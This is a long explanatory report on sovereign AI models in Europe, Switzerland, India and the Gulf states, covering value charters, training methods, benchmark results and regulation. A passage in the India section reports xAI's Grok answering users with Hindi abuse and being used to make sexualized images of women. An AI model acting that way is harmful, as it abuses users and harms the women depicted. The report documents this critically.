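Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, is a French company funded mostly by private investors. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion funding round in 2025, and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, also owns a stake. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways, but the company has not published a document that sets out those differences for its models. Its 2023 model Mixtral worked in English, French, Italian, German and Spanish. Mistral warned in the model card for its first chat model that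 the model had no moderation mechanisms. In 2025 the company made a more concrete European choice by licensing articles from the French news agency AFP for its chatbot, though only testing can show whether the chatbot's answers are more French than those of its rivals.

Universities and companies built EuroLLM with EU research grants and trained it on a European public supercomputer. It covers the EU's 24 official languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, but about half of its training text is English. Its developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions in many languages and said they had not aligned it with human preferences. EuroLLM therefore covers European languages but has no stated European position on contested questions.

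OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, research centres and companies led by Charles University in Prague, began work in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. The total budget is about 2 percent of what Mistral raised in one round. The consortium plans open models for all official EU languages and those of countries hoping to join. It promises "alignment with European values", which it ties to working within Europe's regulatory framework. In practice, "European values" means lawful data, published methods and attention to small languages. These commitments leave open what a model should say about abortion or a disputed border.

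### Switzerland's charter for Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a new public supercomputer prompted the decision to build the model, and the team also wanted control over the technology and responsible use of data. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, told a Swiss audience in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026) that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals".

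#### What the charter contains

The Swiss AI Charter has eleven articles and is just over two pages long. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an expression of Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Most of it would suit a chatbot from any democracy. The model should be accurate, admit uncertainty, refuse harmful requests, refer people with legal or medical problems to professionals, and say that it is an AI. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and rules out any form of self-preservation or power-seeking.

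The charter is most distinctly Swiss in Article 7, which calls for consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, decentralized solutions, and steady steps instead of abrupt change. Under Article 3, the model should not take sides too soon or privilege one culture over another, though it may defend fundamental rights. The charter is unusual for a national one because it prescribes some restraint in promoting national views. Its preference for gradual change is still a political position, which users who want revolutionary change would notice.

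#### How the charter entered the training

Only 226 of the nearly 4.2 million examples in the first stage of fine-tuning came from the charter. Most of its influence came later, when the team trained the model on which answers to prefer.

They first used Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate controversial prompts from those whose answers do not depend on ideology. It agreed with human labels 73 percent of the time, though the human labelers were unanimous on only 52 percent of the items. An existing reward model then scored answers to the 380,537 ordinary prompts, and they used the charter for the 72,698 controversial ones.

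For each controversial prompt, five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, some in the voice of invented people and some as a character based on the charter. An early version of Apertus wrote ten more. Qwen3-32B then read the whole charter and rated how well each answer followed it, from 1 to 9. The team took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ that the judge assigned to each:

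$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k \cdot p(k)$$

If the judge gives a 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the answer scores 7.1. The judge also compared the five best answers in pairs. In the final step, an answer's reward was its rank against the ten that Apertus had written, where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th:

$$R_q = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\{s_j \le s\}$$

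An answer that scores at least as well as eight of the ten gets 0.8. Training then makes high-ranked answers more likely. The reward is relative, so if all ten answers handled neutrality badly, the best of them would still get 1.0.

A Chinese model thus decided in tens of thousands of cases what a Swiss charter required. To check this judge, the team had a model make good answers progressively worse, for instance by adding false facts or typing errors, and tested whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can detect bad answers, but not that it interprets neutrality or consensus as the Swiss do, and the charter leaves much open to interpretation. Companies that offer Apertus as a chatbot can also choose whether to include a recommended instruction that summarizes the charter.

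#### How the team measured agreement

The researchers recruited 163 Swiss residents through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, and analyzed answers from the 88 percent who passed an attention check. Participants rated how far chatbots should follow each article, on a five-point scale from "always" to "definitely not". On average, 71.8 percent of answers were "always" and 19 percent were "usually". The researchers report 97.3 percent agreement after excluding neutral answers, although the eleven rates in their table average 96.4 percent. With neutral answers included, agreement was about 91 percent.

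The survey shows that a small group of residents found little to object to in the charter, which is weaker than Hernández-Cano and colleagues' conclusion that it "captures shared Swiss values". Few people anywhere would reject accuracy or courtesy, and the survey had no respondents from other countries, so it can't show what is Swiss about the answers. Respondents also never had to choose between two versions of a rule. When the team asked people to rank the articles, reliable facts came first by a wide margin, while the article on collective decision-making, the most Swiss of all, was among the lowest.

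Participants did not write the text, either. The initiative has said it will open the charter to broader participation. In July 2026, with version 1.5 of the model, it renamed the document the Apertus Charter (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The new name suits a model that the team wants people to use worldwide, but it weakens the model's claim to be a national one.

#### Who uses it

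Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that the model had been downloaded more than four million times and had at least 70 known deployments. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, partly because its migration office handles sensitive papers in several languages. But an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with the model, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

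Swiss residents seem to trust the kind of institution that built it. In a 2025 EPFL AI Center survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, 57 percent trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities. But the most used tool was ChatGPT, at 70 percent, and a charter can only shape conversations with a model that follows it.

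### The Brussels effect

Apertus also shows how EU rules can affect models built outside the EU. Its developers wanted it to meet the AI Act, although Switzerland had no vote on the law. They trained on public data and removed pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even from copies collected years earlier. Such restrictions reduced performance in a test on the smaller version of the model, where removing fine-tuning data with restrictive licences lowered the average score on 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) gave the Apertus training summary the highest marks of any it assessed.

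Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company that wants access to a large, strict market may apply that market's rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more. Foreign governments sometimes copy the rules afterwards. Language models partly fit the theory. A developer trains a base model once, so any text it leaves out to comply with EU rules is also missing for users in Brazil. Filters, features and licence terms are easier to vary by country. Meta, for instance, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 4 models, so European law reduced what Europeans could use without spreading EU rules abroad.

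Critics accuse the EU of a double standard because it wants independence from foreign technology while setting rules for foreign developers. American officials are the loudest critics. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The criticism is more persuasive when it comes from small countries, because their developers must follow European rules and they have little power to impose their own rules on Europe.

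The Commission replied to American tariff threats in August 2025 that regulating economic activity on its own territory is the EU's sovereign right. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also pointed to how the rules were made, describing the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The same rules bind European firms, and Mensch was among the executives who asked the EU in July 2025 to pause parts of the Act for two years. This is good evidence that the rules are not simply protectionist.

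Democracies cannot easily claim the argument from territory as theirs alone, because Xi Jinping made the same argument in Wuzhen. The EU's position differs from his in the content of the rules and the procedure behind them, which includes an elected parliament and courts that can strike a measure down. Uuk describes a renewed EU push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. This push is separate from the AI convention of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body.

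### Foreign chips and foreign clouds

Europe's legal power over AI companies far exceeds its industrial power. Training Apertus required 4,096 Nvidia chips for three months, and EuroLLM and Mistral also used Nvidia hardware. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have given ten EU members almost unrestricted access to advanced American chips and capped sales to the other 17, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect, but the rule showed that Washington could use export licences to divide the EU's single market.

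Cloud services create a more immediate dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European market and European providers about 15 percent, by Synergy Research Group's 2025 estimate. American law can compel these American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never be handed over in this way. The American companies offer "sovereign" clouds with European staff and data centres. EuroStack, a coalition of European firms and researchers, wants public bodies to favour European suppliers. Opponents warn that this would raise prices and weaken services.

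Because Apertus is an open model, a canton can change hosts and keep using the same model. Amazon and Microsoft both offer it, but so do the Swiss companies Swisscom and Infomaniak. A US export ban would not disable the chips already installed in Lugano, though it would make the next version of Apertus harder to train. The United States also depends on Europe, since Nvidia's most advanced chips cannot be made without machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

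## India's dispute over Gemini and its own language models

India had no rules for chatbot answers when its government first objected to one in February 2024, about two months before a general election. The answer, from Google's Gemini, was about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Within three weeks the government had claimed the power to approve AI models and then given it up. It has since regulated lightly and spent public money on Indian models, whose sponsors talk mostly about languages and public services.

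### Gemini's answer about Modi

The journalist Arnab Ray asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist and posted the answer on X. According to the South China Morning Post, Gemini replied that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". According to GZERO Media's *A warning from India*, the answer cited the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's party, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities.

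Ray's screenshots also showed the same question about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* reported that Gemini called the matter "complex and highly contested" for Zelensky and suggested a Google search for Trump. An Indian critic could therefore complain of unequal treatment without defending Modi's record. However, the Trump answer looks like the result of a filter for election questions, which Google had announced in December 2023 and may not yet have extended to India, so the difference may not reflect any view of Modi.

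On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, wrote on X that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of India's Intermediary Rules and "several provisions of the Criminal code". He did not say which provisions, or explain why it was unlawful to report what some experts think. Rule 3(1)(b) obliges intermediaries not to host or publish obscene or otherwise unlawful information. It fits a chatbot awkwardly, because Indian law defines an intermediary as a company that carries other people's messages, and Gemini had composed its own. China had settled this point in 2023 by making the provider responsible as the producer.

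A Google spokesperson said the company had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics and current events. Google did not defend the answer or concede that it was illegal. The government was preparing a formal notice to Google, according to afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*. On 12 March Google announced that it had begun restricting Gemini's answers to questions about the Indian election. Indian officials had obtained a change in a foreign model's behaviour without a court order, but the model now declined to answer instead of giving an answer that India had chosen.

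### The permission rule and its withdrawal

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to warn users, through a consent pop-up, that the output could be wrong, according to Mondaq. The ministry also told platforms not to allow bias or discrimination, or to "threaten the integrity of the electoral process". The Internet Governance Project (2024) linked the advisory to the Gemini episode and the coming election.

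For two weeks, India asked for something close to China's pre-release approval, but without China's list of risks or any test that a company could pass. Experts cited by IAPP pointed out that the ministry had not defined terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet", and they feared that the requirement would stifle startups. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the American AI company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW.

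The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, presumably because of industry concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The new version dropped the requirements for prior permission and status reports. Platforms still had to make sure that nobody used their AI models to produce content that Rule 3(1)(b) forbids. Mondaq names eight reported recipients, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the Indian social network ShareChat, but not OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

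Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, reads the reversal as a sign of agility. It also shows a problem for any government in India's position. The values India objected to were an American company's, but a licensing rule would also have applied to Indian developers, who had fewer lawyers. Google could adjust one product and carry on, while a small company in Bengaluru with an unfinished model would have had to wait for a permission that nobody knew how to grant.

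Officials have since complained about other foreign chatbots. In March 2025 the ministry contacted X after xAI's chatbot Grok answered Indian users with Hindi abuse and blunt remarks about politicians. In January 2026 the ministry gave X 72 hours to report what the company had done about sexualized images of women that users were making with Grok. This complaint had far broader support than Chandrasekhar's. Governments in Europe and Southeast Asia objected to the same images, and the EU has since banned AI systems that make them.

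### BharatGen and Sarvam

On 7 March 2024, between the two advisories, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of public computing and grants with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that by July 2026 the mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and sanctioned 9.3 million hours of processor time for 237 projects (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

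Its largest beneficiary is BharatGen, a non-profit consortium of nine institutes led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The consortium received ₹1,058.82 crore in September 2025, about a tenth of the mission's budget, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. India's science department had already approved ₹235 crore. BharatGen's first model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes training it from scratch on a corpus that was just over 25 percent Indian-language text. Param-2 followed in February 2026 with 17 billion parameters and support for all 22 languages in the Indian constitution's official list. BharatGen says it trained Param-2 from scratch too, and it developed the training pipeline with the American chipmaker Nvidia.

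Sarvam is a Bengaluru startup funded by private investors as well as the mission. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) notes that Sarvam developed its 2025 model, Sarvam-M, from Mistral's Mistral-Small. Sarvam then trained two models of its own, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and launched them at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, sort Indian models by origin. To reach their top tier, a model must be trained from scratch by an Indian organization, on computing under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data. They place Sarvam's two models in this tier, and Param-2 only provisionally because they had not verified every criterion. Forbes India's *Five new sovereign AI models signal India’s bold leap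 at AI Summit* says Sarvam trained "on Indian data", but Agarwal and Jain say only that Sarvam curated its datasets internally. Public support has also gone to Varya, a video generator that Avataar AI derived from an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba and adapted to Indian settings.

Of the 12 organizations in the mission's main model programme, only Sarvam has published results across several kinds of task. Ten had published none in the areas that Agarwal and Jain surveyed. Some of the models are unfinished, so the missing results don't prove that they are weak, but without results the public can't judge what it has paid for. Agarwal works for the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the national identity system Aadhaar. Forbes India reports that the authority uses Sarvam's technology for voice services and fraud detection, so he is not a disinterested judge of the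 company, though his paper relies on published scores that readers can check.

### Results on Indian-language tests

The strongest evidence for Sarvam's models is in conversation and translation. The table compares them with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, using scores out of 100 from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by Nvidia and the Indian research group AI4Bharat.

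| Test | Sarvam-105B | Sarvam-30B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian examination questions (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Facts about India, asked in Indian languages | 51.2 | 36.6 | 61.8 |
| Following precise instructions | 82.9 | 45.5 | 85.0 |
| Usefulness in conversation (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 77.6 |
| Translation from English (Indic Translation Bench) | 81.5 | 2.8 | 58.7 |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the conversation test, so Sarvam's lead is unlikely to come from bias in its favor. Sarvam's lead in translation is less secure, because Gemma did better on another translation test, WMT24++. Nvidia and AI4Bharat conclude that models specialized in Indian languages don't consistently beat broadly multilingual ones. Nvidia has an interest in the comparison because it develops some of the competing models, but its results agree with those of researchers who don't.

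*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,471 short questions about India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the questions from Indian textbooks and reference works, and three human annotators reviewed them. In English, Gemma 4 31B answered 62.2 percent correctly and Sarvam-30B 48.7 percent. Gemma also scored higher in every Indian language tested. On questions about Indian culture, Sarvam's score fell from 44.4 percent in English to 36.0 percent in Hindi, while Gemma's rose from 65.2 to 69.9. A smaller Google model judged the answers, but the ranking was the same when answers had to match the reference wording exactly. Despite its name, Sarvam-30B uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each word it processes, but this explains only part of the gap. On the examination questions, a Google model that uses about 4 billion at a time scored 85.6,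 eleven points above Sarvam-30B.

Tests of manners come closer to measuring what people mean by a culturally Indian model. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 578 items written by native speakers of Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, whose meaning depends on convention. In one, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands before they go, meaning they should stay and eat. Sarvam-105B took this for advice about hygiene, and the other four models also misunderstood it. All five mistook a Punjabi elder's "you look quite thin", an expression of care, for mockery. Gemma 4 31B scored highest overall despite having no special training in Indian languages. The test used Indian languages typed in Latin letters, which is common in everyday messages but may not suit every model equally.

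The test results also need to be read with caution. When Nvidia and AI4Bharat audited the examination questions, they discarded more than 3,500 as beyond repair, many of them incomplete. In general reasoning, Sarvam-105B remains well behind the best foreign models. Agarwal and Jain report that it scored 11.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 64.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

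### Languages, public services and caste

The sponsors of these models rarely claim that an Indian model should hold particular opinions. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs BharatGen, said in NDTV's *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future* that people who don't know where a model's data came from or why it behaves as it does "don't really control it". BharatGen releases models that courts, hospitals and banks can run on their own machines, even without an internet connection. Sarvam advertises voice services for the many Indians who are not comfortable in English, according to Hindustan Times' *Amid Modi's sovereign AI push, a look at 3 models* (2026). These are claims about access and control, and a government could fully accept them without having a view on how a chatbot should describe the prime minister.

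Caste is the clearest case in which foreign developers may have missed something particular to India. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They coded the characters' religion or caste by hand and compared the results with census data. The government classes 25 percent of Indians as Scheduled Castes, 9 percent as Scheduled Tribes and 35 percent as Other Backward Classes, groups that qualify for affirmative action. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about dominant castes and Hindus far more often than their share of the population. Asking for "a different" story only sometimes reduced the imbalance. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model exaggerated imbalances in its training text, much as reward training can make a model give a modest majority's answer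 almost every time. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and newer models may do better.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) covers more recent models and signals a person's caste through typical characteristics instead of naming it. When a passage gave too little information to choose between two people, open models still tended to pick the stereotyped answer. Their average bias score for caste was 0.60, where zero means no lean either way, and no other category scored higher. Two commercial models scored lower, Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.15. The gap suggests that foreign developers can reduce caste bias if they work at it.

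Training a model in India does not by itself free it from bias, because Indian text carries caste prejudice too. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, proposes pairing a model with a second one that steers its wording away from such bias. It reports that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, leans strongly toward dominant castes, but the models it set out to correct include an Indian one, OpenHathi, which Sarvam adapted early on from Meta's Llama 2. The mission's call for proposals favoured models aligned with India's "societal context", but developers still have to decide whether a model should reflect Indian society, where most people identify strongly with their caste, or the constitution, which forbids caste discrimination.

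### Light regulation and public computing

The ministry published its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their seven principles include fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint". The drafters advised against a separate AI law for now and relied on existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights. They also proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators. The government still acts against specific harms, and in February 2026 it required platforms to label AI-generated content.

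This choice suits a country that uses far more AI than it makes. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that India has the second-largest number of AI users in the world, so blocking foreign models would hurt many people. The backlash of March 2024 had also shown that Indian startups would resist licensing. Their more pressing problem was access to expensive chips, which the state could supply without judging their models' answers. Agarwal and Jain warn that under the light approach, each sector may test AI in its own way, making the results impossible to compare.

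Public computing can give Indians another chatbot, but it does not change what Gemini tells them, which was the original complaint. In June 2026 the American limits on Anthropic's models shifted the argument from offensive answers toward the danger of losing access. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned in November that foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). His company sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this warning. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that it was "misplaced" to think data centres and language models automatically bring sovereignty, and said India still lacked talent, energy and patient investors, among other things. Sarvam's own training run supports Elias's caution, because it took place in an Indian data centre but relied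 on Nvidia chips.

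## Arabic models built for Islamic values in the Gulf states

Unlike most sponsors of Indian models, developers in the Gulf make explicit claims about values. HUMAIN (2025), a Saudi state company, launched a chatbot in August 2025 and promised "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance". Developers rarely explain in such announcements how they achieve this alignment. The most detailed public account comes from Qatar, where the team behind the Fanar model has described how it chose text, trained the model's answers and built filters.

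### The models and their state backers

The United Arab Emirates has two families of models, Falcon and Jais. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon in 2023 as an open model trained mainly on English, and added an Arabic version in 2025. Jais also appeared in 2023. Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, built it with a local university and the American chipmaker Cerebras, and trained it on both Arabic and English.

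Saudi Arabia's ALLaM began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes expanding a model's vocabulary and training it on mixed Arabic and English text so that it learned Arabic without losing its English. Some early versions started from Meta's Llama 2. Humain later took over the work, and its free app, Humain Chat, runs on a newer version, ALLaM 34B. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns all of Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 (Arab News, *Saudi-owned Arabic app HUMAIN Chat launches in Kingdom*, 2025).

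Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first version, according to *Fanar* (2025). The current model, Fanar-27B, is a further-trained version of Google's open model Gemma 3 (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, *Fanar 2.0*, 2026).

### Choosing the text and the reviewers

Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but makes up only about 0.5 percent of text on the web, so developers can't be very selective about training text. The Fanar team trained Gemma further on about 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), split almost evenly between Arabic and English with some computer code. One filter removed advertisements and adult content. Some of the Arabic was machine-translated from English, which fills gaps in science but carries over English-language assumptions. The team also left Quranic verses out of the training data, presumably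 because misquoting a verse is a serious error. The model quoted verses anyway, so the team trained it to mark each one for a separate program to check.

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organizations helped compile the training data for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. For ALLaM 34B, Humain cites more than 600 domain experts and 250 evaluators. Its announcement leaves out who they were, which religious schools they followed and how they settled disagreements. These numbers are evidence of effort, but not of whose values the experts applied.

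### One question, step by step

Abbas and colleagues use an example to show how the parts of Fanar fit together. A user asks in Arabic whether sex before marriage is permissible. One possible answer is that it is a personal choice and entirely acceptable if both people consent and the setting is safe. Many Western users would find this answer unremarkable, but it contradicts Islamic law.

Gemma's original training text contained support for either answer, so the Fanar team tried to change the model's preference through fine-tuning. They studied answers that users of their chatbot had flagged as offensive and wrote templates for similar questions. Other open models, some without safety training, then produced answers that fitted Arab norms and answers that violated them. Models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere scored the answers, and the team kept a pair only if the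 better answer led by at least one point. The team then used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the rejected one. The final stage used 280,000 pairs on all subjects.

In the live service, a small classifier first decides whether a question concerns Islam. If it does, the question goes to a separate system. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, in which a second classifier sorts questions into nine types, such as prayer times, inheritance or religious rulings. It sorted 90.1 percent of 700 test questions correctly. For a ruling, the system retrieves documents on Islamic jurisprudence and writes an answer from them, with citations and a statement of when the ruling applies. If the answer needs a verse, a lookup tool supplies the exact words. If a user asks which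 contraceptive suits an unmarried couple, the first classifier could well treat that as a health question and leave it to the general model.

A filter called FanarGuard checks the answer last. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and for cultural alignment, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking an answer. Abbas and colleagues label the "personal choice" answer safe but culturally misaligned, along with a recipe for Caribbean cake soaked in rum and advice that a person may keep their distance from parents who disapprove of their lifestyle. Writing a song in the style of the Quran fails on both harmlessness and cultural alignment.

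### How the filter learned Arab norms

Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) trained the *FanarGuard* filter on 468,000 questions and answers. They produced the cultural examples by instructing models to answer some questions according to Arab and Middle Eastern norms and others according to Western ones. Four models, two from Alibaba, one from Google and one from Cohere, then rated the answers. The researchers averaged the ratings for safety but used the lowest one for culture, so each answer's cultural score came from whichever foreign model rated it most strictly. They also translated the examples between English and Arabic with Google Translate, which in one case turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

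To check the filter, three bilingual annotators rated 1,448 answers. The filter's scores differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. This comparison slightly favours the filter, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than an average of two. The annotators did better on correlation, at 0.64 against the filter's 0.54.

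The same annotators judged about 20 percent of the answers from Fanar and ALLaM to be misaligned, compared with 30 to 37 percent for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Most of the questions came from conversations in which users complained about Fanar, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. This should also have put Fanar at a disadvantage, which makes its lead over the foreign models more convincing.

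### Western bias in early Arabic models

The case for Arab models rests partly on an experiment that predates most of them. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested 16 models that had learned Arabic, including GPT-4, Jais and several trained only on Arabic text. They collected 20,368 Arab and Western names, foods, drinks, cities and other items, and took 628 sentences from posts on Twitter. In 250 of the sentences the context was clearly Arab, such as a mention of prayer or Arab cooking. The researchers removed one word from each sentence and measured how probable each model considered Arab and Western replacements. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the Arab words and $b_1, \dots, b_M$ the Western ones, the bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the Western word more probable:

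$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{N M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{P(b_j) > P(a_i)\}$$

Each Arab word is paired with each Western word, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it prefers the Western word. In sentences about Arab life, a well-adapted model should score close to zero, but the models mostly scored between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as in neutral sentences. Models trained only on Arabic did somewhat better than multilingual ones but still scored high. Giving a model a few Arab examples first lowered its score.

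Naous and colleagues call this a preference for Western culture. But a model that chose at random would also score 50 percent, so the result is better evidence that the models missed Arab cues than that they favoured Western words. Other parts of the study do point to bias. Models used words such as "poor" more often in stories about characters with Arab names, and they more often misjudged sentences as negative when those sentences contained Arab names or foods.

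The study also suggests why Arabic text alone didn't solve the problem. Of six common Arabic training collections, Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western content, because many of its articles are about Western subjects, while local news and Twitter posts had the least. A developer who picks Wikipedia for its quality may therefore import the outlook the model was supposed to replace. The experiment measured foods and names rather than moral judgements, and its models are several generations old.

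### What later tests have found

*Fanar 2.0*, by Abbas and colleagues, compares newer models. PalmX tests knowledge of Islamic culture, and ACVA tests agreement with Arab cultural values. The last column comes from the Fanar team's own test of cultural alignment in conversation. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Origin | PalmX, Islamic part | ACVA | Fanar team's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
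| Fanar-27B | Qatar | 85.4 | 82.7 | 4.32 |
| ALLaM-7B | Saudi Arabia | 84.6 | 76.8 | 4.10 |
| Jais 2 70B | UAE | 89.0 | 76.3 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 83.4 | 80.2 | 3.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 86.8 | 79.5 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 82.8 | 79.7 | 3.49 |

Foreign models answer questions about Islam roughly as well as the Gulf models do, and all three foreign models beat ALLaM-7B and Jais 2 on ACVA. Fanar and ALLaM lead clearly only on the Fanar team's test. The team ran that test after every stage of training and used results like these to choose its data, so Fanar's score partly reflects preparation for the test. ALLaM's score of 4.10 is better evidence because a rival institute gave it.

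An ethics test was even less favorable to the Gulf models. IslamTrust has 406 multiple-choice questions about moral principles on which Muslim scholars agree. *Fanar-Sadiq*, by Abbas and colleagues, reports scores of 95.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 95.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 83.2 for Fanar-27B and 57.4 for ALLaM-7B. Fanar reached 94.2 with its retrieval system. These results are credible because developers have little reason to publish results that make their own model look bad. But a model can pick the correct Islamic answer from a list and still tell a user who hasn't mentioned religion that sex before marriage is a personal choice. The Gulf developers mainly try to change that second kind of answer.

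Retrieval helped most with open questions about religious facts, where Fanar-Sadiq scored 65.4 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.6 percent. On inheritance problems, Fanar-Sadiq scored 72.2 percent and Gemini 94.5 percent, even though Fanar-Sadiq has a dedicated calculator. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the system may compute the right shares and then choose the wrong answer option.

A model's scores can also vary widely between tests of the same name. On the Islamic part of PalmX, ALLaM-7B scored 84.6 in *Fanar 2.0* but 45.5 in *Fanar-Sadiq*, although the same institute produced both papers in the same month. The papers score multiple-choice answers differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Both tested a much smaller model than ALLaM 34B, which Humain Chat uses. Humain says Cohere verified ALLaM 34B as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world. That claim excludes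 models built elsewhere, and Cohere used MMLU, a general knowledge exam that doesn't measure Islamic values.

### Whose Islam, and whose Arab culture

Fatehkia and colleagues define cultural awareness as respect for norms that Arab societies "widely" recognize. They chose topics on which Arab and Western answers contrast sharply, and deliberately set aside differences among Arab communities. This makes the filter easier to build but also makes Arab culture look more uniform than it is. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) raises this issue in its subtitle, "A Homogenous Culture or Diverse Ones?"

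A person's inheritance can depend on which school of Islamic law is applied. If a man leaves only a paternal grandfather and a full brother, the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools, gives the grandfather everything, while the other three divide the estate equally. Fanar's inheritance calculator shows both results in such disputes, but it covers only Sunni law. If a man leaves a daughter and a brother, Sunni law gives each of them half, while Shia law gives the daughter everything. A Shia family in Bahrain or eastern Saudi Arabia that relied on the calculator could deprive the daughter of half her inheritance.

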